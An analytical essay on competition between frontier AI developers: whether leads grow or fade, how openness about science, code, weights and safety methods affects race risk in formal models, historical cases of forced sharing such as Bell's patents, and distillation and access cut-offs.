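Rankings such as Epoch's mostly compare released models, but developers may have better ones in house. METR saw results for three internal Anthropic models that were better than any the public had seen. The newsletter writer thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from released models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made one jump and otherwise kept its old pace. Including the more recent internal models, however, raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

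The comparison between companies has the same problem. OpenAI's 5-point margin in April 2026 doesn't account for Claude Mythos Preview, because Epoch's table has no score for it. AISI counted Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest advances in hacking ability it had seen. Anthropic may therefore have been much closer to OpenAI that month than the ranking suggests, or even ahead.

Rankings also don't measure the head start a company gets from using a model in its own research before selling it. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the state of the art, it now waits 14 days before using that model to work on future models, except for safety research.

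A leader may also slow down by choice. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the model's behaviour. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. Six weeks is nearly as long as the typical model has spent at the top of Epoch's index. If a rival takes the lead in the meantime, that will be weak evidence about whether leads fade by themselves. Thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has at times given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, though outsiders can't check how much it gave up.

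Tests can hide a gap too. Suppose a follower always makes four times as many mistakes as the leader. On a hard test, the leader fails 10 per cent of the questions and the follower 40 per cent, a difference of 30 percentage points. Once both have improved enough to fail only 1 and 4 per cent, the difference is 3 points, although the follower still makes four times as many mistakes. Epoch reduces this problem by combining more than 50 tests of varying difficulty, but it needs new tests that the best models can't yet pass. Epoch has also changed the index's statistical method (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so scores from different editions may not match exactly.

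### What would count for each position

If leads grow by themselves, the leading company's margin should grow with each generation of models, and grow fastest where AI does the most research. Its followers should take longer to reach each new level, or at least fall further behind in capability. Staying in first place doesn't show that a lead is growing, since OpenAI stayed first for most of a year while its margin rose and fell.

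If leads fade, margins should shrink after each advance, and knowing who is ahead now should be little help in predicting who will make the next one. The rapid closing of OpenAI's lead in April 2026 fits this pattern, as does the reversal in revenue. Stronger support would be developers outside the three leading companies cutting their lag on new, difficult tests, including tests of long tasks, while the leaders were working at full speed.

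On the threshold view, gaps between companies would stay small or shrink for years, then start to widen once AI did enough of the research at one company. The change that METR found around October 2025 could be the start of that widening. This would be convincing only if Anthropic pulled away from rivals that had automated less of their research, and the gap kept growing after those rivals had time to respond. If OpenAI and Google sped up by the same amount at about the same time, the three could stay close together while everyone else fell behind.

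That last outcome would also fulfil Anthropic's 2023 forecast, because it allows for several winners. The forecast would hold even if the three companies kept overtaking each other every few weeks, as long as nobody else caught up. The lags of companies such as Meta, xAI, Alibaba and Z.ai will therefore be the more informative figures in 2027. In the first half of 2026, those lags ranged from about four to eight months on Epoch's index.

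## What openness would do to the gap and to the race

How far a follower lags depends partly on what the leader shares. In Sytsma's gap equation, openness strengthens catch-up, but a single release narrows the gap without changing its growth rate, while a lasting policy lowers the growth rate itself. Suppose a leader is 4 times as capable as its rival, and the logarithmic gap between them has a growth rate of 0.14 a year. If the leader publishes a method that cuts its advantage to 2 times and then shares nothing more, its advantage will return to 4 times in about five years. If it keeps publishing, and this adds 0.2 a year to catch-up, the gap closes instead. Stopping a stronger feedback, such as Sytsma's flywheel, would require much faster sharing.

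Even complete openness leaves a gap, because followers need time to understand and use what they receive. If that takes two months, a leader whose capability doubles every 12 months stays 1.12 times as capable as the followers, and one whose capability doubles every 3 months stays 1.59 times as capable.

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes between openness about science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, because each can affect a race differently. Releasing a model's weights has since become another important choice. The competitors in this section are mostly AI developers, though in some of the race models they are states.

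### Science and code

Bostrom expects that if every developer has the same algorithms, the remaining differences in performance will come mainly from computing power and data. Publishing research therefore narrows the gap most between developers with similar computing power and data.

A paper alone is less useful to a follower than it might seem. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, points out that a published result can be hard to reproduce because it depends so much on small settings and on the computers. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, compare part of the skill of training a model to a craft, which people learn by trial and error and seldom write down.

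Code saves the follower much of this work, which is why Krakovna considers it more dangerous to share than papers or data. If a developer released all the code for an AGI, anyone with enough computing power could run it, and nobody could easily shut it down. She suggests that a developer might publish the code that defines the system's goals but withhold the code that makes it good at achieving them. Outsiders could then check the goals without learning how to build an AGI.

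The effect also depends on timing. Bostrom notes that research published long before the decisive stage of a race would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness may reduce the leader's final lead only slightly. A developer could start open and become secretive later. But rivals who know this can't treat its present openness as a guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI.

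### Weights and data

Publishing a model's weights immediately gives the finished model to anyone who can afford to run it. Other developers can also adapt the model without paying to train one from scratch. Many did so after the weights of Meta's Llama model leaked in March 2023. Azoulay and colleagues calculate that by the end of that year, 30 per cent of the language models that start-ups and academic groups introduced were built on Llama or two of its descendants.

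Publishing a model's weights doesn't give followers the means to train the next model. Meta planned to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth about $10 billion at retail prices. Azoulay and colleagues argue that even if Meta published its weights, control of those chips would let it decide how to train later versions. Open weights therefore narrow the gap in what people can use more than the gap in what developers can build. The gap in what developers can build would narrow further if followers could use the released model to speed up their own research.

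According to Bostrom, openness about data works much like openness about science and code, but it also raises the problem of users' privacy. Many data sets are useful for only one application, and researchers can often find a different data set that works equally well. Sharing data would matter more where a leader's advantage comes from its users, as in web search. But a single release would help followers only temporarily, because the leader's users keep producing new data.

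### Safety methods, capabilities and goals

Sharing a method that prevents accidents without improving performance leaves the capability gap almost unchanged and lets a follower be careful without spending months developing the method. Bostrom considers this kind of openness clearly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else.

The leader may still lose something by sharing its safety procedures. Azoulay and colleagues count these procedures among the assets that help established companies keep rivals out, because regulators and customers may trust a company that has already shown its systems are safe. Strict safety rules would give companies with the necessary procedures a further advantage, which sharing those procedures would reduce.

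Followers can learn from information on capabilities what is possible and how far behind they are, even if it contains no technical details. This information also helps governments and the public prepare. Bostrom thinks it could make a government more likely to take over a leading project, because officials would know when and where to intervene. Openness about science and code could make a takeover less likely by spreading AI development across many countries.

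It can be hard to reveal capabilities without giving away methods. Anthropic cited that risk when it removed details from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed.

Openness about goals and plans has little direct effect on the gap, but it can change how competitors respond to it. If a follower believes it will share in the benefits of the leader's success, it has less reason to rush. A published statement of good intentions may not be enough to persuade it. Bostrom suggests that competitors could also own shares in each other or set up joint research projects, so that each would gain if another succeeded.

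### When a leader can't afford to wait

Bostrom's main concern about openness is that it could leave competitors too close together. Suppose a developer has built a very powerful AI system and needs six more months to make it safe. If it leads by a year, it can do the work and still finish first, but if it leads by only a month, it has to choose between safety and winning.

The number of close competitors matters too. If each has a one in five chance of being willing to proceed without safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is 49 per cent with three competitors and 89 per cent with ten.

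The same problem arises if safety makes a system less effective. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a large lead could accept the slower system for a while, but one with a small lead would fall behind.

A lead helps safety only if it is long enough and the leader chooses to use it for safety. Models have typically held the top of Epoch's index for about seven weeks, so a developer that paused alone for six months would already expect to lose its place. For now, more openness would therefore do little to reduce the leader's freedom to pause without falling behind. It would reduce that freedom more if AI research automation began to give one developer a much longer lead.

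Openness may also speed up progress, leaving less time to prepare for advanced AI. Bostrom expects safety research to be fairly open anyway, so more openness would help it less than it would help other AI research. But he thinks faster progress matters less than the closeness of the race, because a modest increase in openness would speed up progress only modestly.

### The case for openness

A leader far enough ahead to wait can also ignore everyone else. If one company or government has far better AI than its rivals, other people have to rely on its judgement and good intentions. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, arguing in 2015 that the best defence against misuse of AI was to let as many people as possible have it. Bostrom agrees that openness makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits for itself.

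He uses a simple model to explain why secrecy favours large organisations. Suppose a lone researcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding any particular idea within a certain time, and a team of ten such researchers has a 65 per cent chance. The table shows how their chances of building an AI system depend on how many ideas they must find for themselves.

| Ideas still to find | Lone researcher's chance | Team's chance | Team's advantage |
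|---|---|---|---|
| Three, because others keep theirs secret | 0.1% | 28% | 276 times |
| One, because others have published two | 10% | 65% | 6.5 times |

Openness doesn't always help small groups, though. If computing power limits everyone, sharing ideas gives more influence to those who can afford the most chips, such as large companies and governments. And if a small group does make the final discovery, it might gain the kind of power that openness was supposed to prevent.

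Openness also lets outsiders look for mistakes. Bostrom argues that developers can deceive themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because a system that performs badly usually fails a test, while a dangerous flaw may not show until much later. Outside researchers are less likely to share the developer's assumptions. They also earn nothing from selling the system, so they may spend more time on safety. The same access could help them make AI more capable, but there is some reason to expect safety to benefit more.

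A third advantage is that laboratories duplicate less work. Two laboratories that would each spend a year testing the same 100 ideas could instead divide the list, share the results and finish in six months. They could spend the time saved on safety, although in a close race they might use it to go faster.

Some supporters of openness also hope that many AI systems would keep each other in check. Bostrom doubts this, because developers who share code may build systems with the same flaw. He also thinks it would be harder to agree on limits in a world with many powerful AI developers, for example if a new weapon were cheap to make and very expensive to defend against.

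Overall, he thinks a closer race would make it harder to reduce existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's whole future. He recognises that someone who gives more weight to people alive today could reasonably disagree, because for them, receiving some share of the benefits of advanced AI instead of none might matter most.

### How a smaller lead makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the conflict between speed and safety into a mathematical model. Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its score is:

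score = capability − safety level

The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity". With an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

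When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice follows a simple rule:

leader's safety level = lead in capability ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.6. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If it were any more careful, the second team could overtake it by abandoning safety. If the leader then shared research that halved its lead to 0.3, the chance of disaster would rise to 70 per cent.

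But if sharing also built enough trust to halve the enmity between the teams, the chance of disaster would return to 40 per cent. In this model, openness makes a race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

### What teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also used the model to study openness about capabilities, comparing teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. The next table gives the results of their formulas for a race between two teams.

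| Maximum capability | Enmity | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if they know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak. The most capable team wins, so the winner takes large risks only if every team is weak. When teams know each other's capabilities, the winner takes large risks whenever the second team is close behind, even if both are very capable. This is why, in the table, information about rivals usually makes the race more dangerous.

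The last row is an exception. When enmity is low and a team can gain a lot by cutting corners, knowing everyone's capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own. The race is always safest when teams don't even know their own capability, but no developer could stay that ignorant for long.

Adding competitors makes the race much more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the three risks in the first row rise to 60, 67 and 67 per cent. Openness could increase the danger by letting more developers compete.

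### Races in which luck matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. A state's chance of winning depends on its advantage in performance, which is again capability minus safety:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × advantage))

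Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive an advantage is. A state ahead by 0.2 has a 55 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6 and 99.8 per cent if m is 30.

In the main example, public information about capabilities is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. States that discover they are far apart have less reason to compete, but states that discover they are close may cut corners to get ahead. When luck matters more, cutting corners gains a state less, so rivals that know they are close quickly become more careful. States that don't know each other's capabilities change their behaviour more slowly.

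Above the crossing point, public information may do little harm. If the better performer always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a disaster risk of about 49.5 per cent for both kinds of information with this example's values.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Accurate information might have calmed that race, but the public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 spurred the United States on by showing that it was narrowly behind. The United States launched its own satellite four months later.

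These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because each was chosen to fit one combination of information and distance between rivals. Building more missiles is also different from taking less care with a new technology.

Nobody knows how decisive an advantage in AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m, which measures this decisiveness, to be high when researchers understand how effort turns into results, and low when they are still searching for an approach that works. Telling rivals about capabilities could therefore be riskier if larger training runs bring predictable gains than if progress depends on unexpected discoveries.

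They also consider races in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. Both states then take less care, because each state's caution partly benefits its rival. This version fits open-weight models better than the basic version does, since many developers can run and change the same powerful system.

A related model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that catching up can be dangerous. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state isn't very capable, that state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If sharing closes the gap, the technology could be used more before anyone has made it safe.

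### Who would choose to be open

So far, openness has been something that happens to the race, but developers also choose how open to be. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model this choice for teams that care only about how far ahead they are:

payoff = team's own position − position of its best rival

A team that opens its model gets help from outsiders, such as improvements to the code, and a better reputation, which attracts researchers. Its rivals gain from seeing and using the model. The team opens its model if doing so improves its own position more than its best rival's.

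Suppose teams A, B and C are at positions 10, 9 and 6. The gains in the table are invented and assume that a team learns more from a competitor ahead of it than from one behind it.

| Team | Position | Own gain from opening | Gains to the others | Rise in best rival's position | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | B 1.5, C 3 | 1.5 | Stay closed |
| B | 9 | 1 | A 1.2, C 2 | 1.2 | Stay closed |
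| C | 6 | 1 | A 0.3, B 0.4 | 0.3 | Open |

After C opens, A is at 10.3, B at 9.4 and C at 7. C has cut its distance from A, the leader, from 4 to 3.3, although it has also helped A, which can use everything C publishes without sharing anything in return. A and B still have no reason to open, because the others' choices don't change what each would gain or lose by opening.

If openness is voluntary, the leader can therefore stay closed, and the most useful research may go unshared. If A opened its research, the three teams would make 5.5 units of extra progress in total, compared with 1.7 when C does.

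A government could reward openness, but giving every team the same reward may persuade the wrong teams to open. Raising each team's own gain from 1 to 1.3 would be enough for B to open but not for A. Mladenovic and colleagues make a similar point about the European Union's AI Act, which exempts some open-source developers from certain rules without considering their position in the race.

A leader might also choose to open only part of its work. Suppose opening everything would still bring A 1 unit, but B only 0.5, because B already knows most of it, and C 5. As A releases more, its lead over its closest rival grows until C overtakes B, then shrinks. A does best by releasing two-thirds of its work, which raises its lead from 1 to 1.33. If it released everything, C would draw level. This is one reason a developer might release a model's weights but keep its training data and methods private.

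The model depends on gains nobody has measured, and it assumes every team knows them. It also leaves out profits in other markets. Azoulay and colleagues argue that one "rogue" technology giant might open its models even if other large companies didn't. If the company sells services that run on AI, free models could increase demand for those services, and outside developers would improve the models at little cost to the company. It might also open its models to influence the industry's standards.

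A leader might share more if it received something in return. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain between states in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue a particular technology. The name refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power while they promise not to build nuclear weapons.

When being first is very valuable, this bargain can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. If the follower is too far behind, the leader has little to fear and no reason to share. The leader would keep to such an agreement because the follower could start racing again if the sharing stopped. A follower that relied on regular payments instead would lose this threat once it had fallen too far behind.

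### Whether openness weakens the incentive to innovate

A leader that expects to give away its discoveries may spend less on making them. This objection, usually traced to Schumpeter, is that temporary monopoly profits pay for innovation. Openness would then make existing technology cheaper but could slow the development of new technology.

Bostrom thinks openness's effect on progress depends on whether it is voluntary. If one developer chooses to publish more and would otherwise have spent the money on something unrelated to research, progress probably speeds up, though free technology can discourage other firms from developing their own. If a law or a social norm pushes every developer to share, progress could speed up or slow down.

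Some incentives would remain under such a rule. Copying takes time, so the first firm to use an idea can profit before others catch up. A mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore can also profit from its own deposits, even if every other mining company copies the method.

*Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation* (Daron Acemoglu and Ufuk Akcigit, 2012) models firms that advance step by step, where policy determines how easily a follower can copy the leader. In this model, full protection for every leader isn't best, and leaders far ahead of their rivals should receive more protection than those only slightly ahead.

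This may seem backwards, since a large lead does more to discourage competition, but how a policy treats large leads also affects firms that don't have one yet. Suppose a firm earns 20 when it is one step ahead and 50 when it is two steps ahead, so the second step is worth 30. The table shows what happens if a policy makes some leaders share.

| Policy | Profit one step ahead | Profit two steps ahead | Reward for the second step |
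|---|---|---|---|
| No leader has to share | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Only leaders two steps ahead have to share | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Only leaders one step ahead have to share | 12 | 50 | 38 |

Under the last policy, a leader can escape the duty to share by getting further ahead, so it has more reason to innovate.

The result is a serious objection to making the most advanced AI developers share the most. But Acemoglu and Akcigit looked for the policy that was best for economic growth and consumers, and their model leaves out the risks of a disastrous accident and of one firm gaining political power. Their policy also works by encouraging leaders to widen their lead. If a lead in AI already reinforced itself, the leader might need little extra encouragement, and the added protection could make the leader impossible to catch.

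### What sharing ideas leaves with the leader

Openness about ideas may also change the market less than its supporters or critics expect. Patents on synthetic insulin expired more than twenty years ago, yet Azoulay and colleagues note that Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market because of their brands and distribution. They expect something similar in AI, where they think secrecy and patents are unlikely to keep innovative rivals out for long, but complementary assets could.

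They identify six such assets for developers of foundation models: computing power for training, infrastructure to run models for customers, safety procedures, private training data, user feedback, and influence over the tests that people use to compare models. Success makes several of these easier to acquire, so a leader can give away its methods and still strengthen its position.

Suppose a leader has ten times as much computing power as a follower, and equally good software. The leader then discovers a method that doubles the work each chip can do. If it keeps the method secret, it can do 20 times as much as the follower. If it publishes the method, the follower's output doubles too, so the gap stays at tenfold instead of widening. If the method worked only in very large data centres, publishing it wouldn't help a follower that didn't have one.

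Complementary assets can also lose their value. Researchers have found ways to adapt a large model without retraining all of it, and to transfer much of what it can do to a smaller, cheaper one. In some fields the necessary assets were never scarce. DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on a public database. A university could obtain the computing power required, and academic researchers soon produced a rival called RoseTTAFold.

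## How sharing has worked in practice

The models of openness depend on how much each competitor gains from shared knowledge, and nobody has measured those gains in AI. They are hard to measure in any field because owners usually choose what to share and may share only what is worth little to them. But sometimes knowledge becomes open through a lawsuit, a war or an outside agreement rather than by the owner's choice, and economists can then compare it with similar knowledge that stayed as it was.

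### Bell's free patents

In the 1950s, AT&T's group of companies, the Bell System, ran most of the American telephone network. Its subsidiary Western Electric made more than 90 per cent of the country's telephone equipment, and its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor. The US government sued in 1949, claiming that Bell shut competitors out of the equipment market, partly by refusing to license its patents. Bell settled in 1956 by agreeing to let almost any company use its 7,820 existing patents for free and to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

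Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, studied how other companies used the patents. Inventors must cite the patents they build on, so a patent's citations give a rough count of the later inventions that built on it. The researchers compared 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 other patents from the same years and technical fields that had received the same number of citations before 1949.

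Other companies cited the two groups at almost the same rate until 1954. The terms of the settlement were becoming clear in 1955, and from 1955 to 1960 these companies cited the Bell patents 17 per cent more than they otherwise would have. If the effect was the same for all of Bell's patents, that comes to nearly 1,000 extra citations.

A general boom in electronics doesn't seem to explain the increase. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse already had agreements to use Bell's patents, and the telephone company ITT shared a patent pool with Bell, so the settlement gave these four nothing new. They made 12 per cent of all citations to the Bell patents, but they didn't cite them more after the settlement.

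Newcomers gained the most. Individual inventors and small, young companies cited the Bell patents 32 per cent more, and everyone else 6 per cent more. Bell had charged royalties of only 1 to 6 per cent of a product's price, so the cost may have mattered less than the need to negotiate. Watzinger and colleagues cite earlier research showing that small companies find it harder than large ones to reach licensing deals.

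About 42 per cent of the patents were mainly useful for telephone equipment, the market the government had wanted to open. The researchers found no increase in later inventions in that market. Bell's local telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival could use Bell's inventions for free and still have hardly any customers. In the published version of 2020, Watzinger and colleagues again found a lasting rise in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

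Free patents helped new firms in other industries without weakening Bell's hold on its own industry. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, credited the lawsuit with helping the independent semiconductor industry get started. The settlement barred Bell from competing in that industry.

### Easier access to mice and genes

Academic laboratories also compete to make discoveries. DuPont controlled patents on Cre-lox and Onco, two methods of making genetically engineered mice. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), researchers needed costly licences and had to report to DuPont every year. After DuPont signed agreements in 1998 and 1999 with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, academic researchers only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee.

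Scientists usually describe a new type of mouse in an article, which later users of the mouse cite. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) compared 130 articles about mice that the agreements covered with 2,041 articles about other mice. Citations to the first group rose by 30 per cent relative to the second. The effect grew with time, from 22 per cent in the first three years after an adjustment period to 43 per cent later.

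Most of the extra research came from people who hadn't used a particular mouse before. Citations by senior authors new to a mouse rose by 38 per cent, while the 13 per cent rise among its earlier users could have been due to chance. The new articles also used more keywords that had never appeared with that mouse, which suggests researchers were trying it on different problems.

"New" here means new to a particular mouse, so a famous laboratory using that mouse for the first time would also count. The study therefore shows that easier access brought in a wider range of users, but not whether less successful laboratories caught up with the best ones.

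Celera, the company that raced the public Human Genome Project, kept control of its data on the genes it sequenced first until the public project sequenced them again, up to two years later. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared these genes with those the public project had sequenced first. She estimates that Celera's control reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

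The effect persisted after the genes became public, so a short period of secrecy can have lasting consequences. One possible explanation is that researchers already working on open genes have little reason to switch when others become available. Williams's baseline assumes that the same genes were public from the start. But Celera might not have entered the race if it had expected no exclusive rights, and the public project might then have worked more slowly.

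### German patents and the time it takes to learn

Compulsory licensing after the First World War shows what a whole country can gain from a leader's patents. German firms received 70 per cent of American patents for synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. During the war, the United States confiscated enemy-owned patents, and from 1919 the Chemical Foundation licensed them to American firms at below-market prices.

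*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) divides organic chemistry into 7,248 narrow categories. American firms had licensed at least one of the confiscated patents in 336 of them. Patenting by American inventors rose by about 20 per cent in those 336 categories, relative to the others. Tariffs and better scientific training can't easily explain the difference, because they affected both groups of categories. French inventors, who couldn't get the licences, showed no similar increase.

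The headline figure makes the size of the effect look more certain than it is. When Moser and Voena counted each patent only in its main category, the increase was 8 per cent and not statistically significant. Even by that count, American patenting rose more where firms had taken out more licences.

The full effect took eight or nine years to appear, because a licence gave firms permission to make a product but not the skill. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia couldn't make a gout drug by following a German patent. The German company BASF had omitted critical information from the patent application for its ammonia process, and American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce the process.

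Firms also seemed to learn more from using a patent themselves than from other firms using one. Each licence that the chemical company Du Pont held was associated with 0.051 extra Du Pont patents a year in the same category, compared with 0.014 for each licence held by another firm. Moser and Voena caution that Du Pont may have chosen licences in fields where it already expected to do well. But the ratio of nearly four to one is close to Irwin and Klenow's estimate that memory-chip firms learnt about three times as much from their own output as from a rival's.

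The licences don't seem to have reduced invention in Germany. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that German invention rose by 28 per cent in fields where the United States had imposed licensing. This figure isn't directly comparable with the American 20 per cent because the two studies use patents from different countries. If it were, the ratio of German to American invention would have grown by about 7 per cent in those fields. Together, the studies still suggest that sharing can increase innovation by both the leader and the follower without narrowing the gap between them.

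### Whether the owners stopped inventing

The same cases offer some evidence on whether forced sharing discourages owners from inventing. Bell built on its own patents less often after the settlement, but citations from other companies rose by more than Bell's own fell, so the total still increased. Bell also kept spending about the same share of its revenue on research, though it moved more of that research into telecommunications.

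Bell had unusual reasons to continue its research. Regulators allowed it a set rate of return, so it had little to gain by cutting research, and it could still charge reasonable royalties for patents issued after the settlement. In the published version of their mouse study, Murray and colleagues likewise found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice after the NIH agreements.

These results are weak evidence about the effects of a permanent duty to share. The patents and many of the mice already existed when outsiders gained access, so their owners could not respond by investing less in creating them. Moser and Voena suggest that sharing may have done little harm in the German case because it was a one-time response to an emergency.

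### What AI developers share and keep

Most AI developers decide for themselves what to share. In 2025 and 2026, the main Chinese developers often published their models' weights, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept theirs private and sold access. The three American companies still published test results and safety reports, but these rarely contained enough detail for a rival to repeat the training.

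An open-weight model may not come with that detail either. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that outsiders need nearly all the parts of a model and its development process to reproduce it, but that a developer may release only the weights.

Followers have more reason to publish than leaders do, as in Mladenovic and colleagues' model. The leader also has more to lose, because customers may stop paying for a closed model when a free one is good enough. Closed models still account for about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue, according to an estimate by researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech cited in Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026).

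| | Share of usage | Share of revenue | Revenue share divided by usage share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | 80% | 96% | 1.2 |
| Open models | 20% | 4% | 0.2 |

These figures imply that closed models earn six times as much for the same amount of use. Open models therefore save their users a lot of money but bring in little to pay for the next generation. A developer that publishes weights needs another source of funds, such as cloud services or government support.

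Brookings argues that closed developers keep customers partly because switching is expensive. When OpenAI changed how other programs connected to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications needed costly changes. This hold on customers resembles Bell's control of the telephone network but is much weaker, because Bell could refuse to connect a rival's telephone, while a company that uses Claude can move its software to another model if the saving is large enough. Many heavy users have begun to do so.

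Brookings also describes a pattern in which internet companies supported openness while they were growing and became more closed once they were dominant. If AI developers do the same, today's open followers may stop publishing their best models when they get close to the lead. The article is adapted from a speech in favour of regulation, and its evidence comes mainly from the internet industry, so it points to a possible risk more than it predicts what AI developers will do.

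### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation can transfer some of what a closed model has learnt to another model. A developer sends many questions to the first model, called the teacher, and trains the second, called the student, on its answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. When a competitor does it even though the teacher's owner has forbidden it, it is sharing without consent.

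Collecting another model's answers to train a student model can cost little. At $10 per million tokens, where a token is a short piece of text, a developer would pay $10,000 for a million answers of 1,000 tokens each. Training one of the most advanced models from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer still needs a capable model to start with, computing power and a way to remove bad answers.

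Customers can copy some of a model's behaviour by training their own model on its answers, without knowing how the leader trained the original. This practice, called distillation, weakens the argument that a leader can safely sell its best model because customers won't see how it works. Answers that show each step of the reasoning are especially useful for training, so a developer can protect itself by showing only the conclusion. But that also makes the model less useful to honest customers who want to check its work.

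Distillation, like other kinds of imitation, helps a follower catch up but not overtake. A student model trained only to imitate a teacher is unlikely to become much better than it, and the follower doesn't gain the leader's data centres or its knowledge of which experiments failed. To get ahead, the follower has to add something of its own, such as better data or further training on problems whose answers a computer can check.

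OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done so. Outsiders find such claims hard to judge. Two models may give similar answers because one learnt from the other or because both learnt from the same public text, and plenty of that text now comes from AI models. The best evidence is the accuser's records of who asked what, but publishing them would expose customers and reveal how the accuser detects copying.

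A contract is also weak protection against a company that hides its identity. A developer can close accounts that send suspiciously many questions, but a rival can spread its questions over many accounts. Stricter limits would catch more copying but would also inconvenience more ordinary users.

### When a supplier withdraws access

A closed developer can also stop selling to a competitor. SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with OpenAI's, bought Cursor, which makes a programming tool and was an OpenAI customer. In August 2026, after the purchase, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, with 12 November as the proposed date.

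Withdrawing access can slow a follower. Its products get worse if it can't find an equally good model elsewhere, and its engineers lose a tool they may use for their own research. But the supplier loses revenue and the data it might have collected from those users. If several developers have models of similar quality, the follower can switch to another supplier, and the original supplier may have helped one of its competitors.

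CSET points out that nobody can effectively close a model again once its weights are public. A company that builds on an open model can keep using its copy even if it becomes a competitor of the developer, although the developer may refuse to share the next version.

### Whether a norm of openness could hold

If the leading AI developers agreed to share their discoveries, each would want to check that the others were keeping the agreement, which is easier for some discoveries than for others.

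| What a developer promises to share | What others can check | What it could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Whether the released model runs and performs as claimed | A better model in house |
| Research methods | Whether the published method works | A better method, or a discovery it never mentions |
| Safety methods | Whether the method reduces accidents in other models | Whether the developer uses it in its own |

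Companies have found ways around similar duties before. Under the Bell settlement, patents issued before 24 January 1956 were free, but Bell could charge for later ones. From early 1955, its new patents took longer to appear than other companies' did, which Watzinger and colleagues interpret as a deliberate delay. BASF had published its ammonia patent but left out what others most needed to know. An AI developer could similarly postpone a paper for six months or omit the settings that make a technique work.

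How much a developer gains by cheating depends on how the others can respond. Suppose several laboratories each make one unit of progress a month and share everything. One secretly stops sharing but keeps using the others' work, so its lead grows by one unit a month. After a year the others find out and stop sharing with it. The table shows how long the cheat stays ahead if all discoveries are equally useful and none overlap.

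| Number of laboratories | Lead when the others find out | Time until the lead disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 units | It never does |
| 3 | 12 units | 12 months |
| 5 | 12 units | 4 months |
| 10 | 12 units | 1.5 months |

If one of ten laboratories cheats, the other nine still share with each other, so each gains nine units a month while the cheat gains one. If there are only two laboratories, the honest one has nobody left to share with, and both progress at the same speed. A sharing norm would therefore be hardest to enforce among the two or three developers at the front. If automating AI research made early gains compound, even a larger group might not catch up with the cheat.

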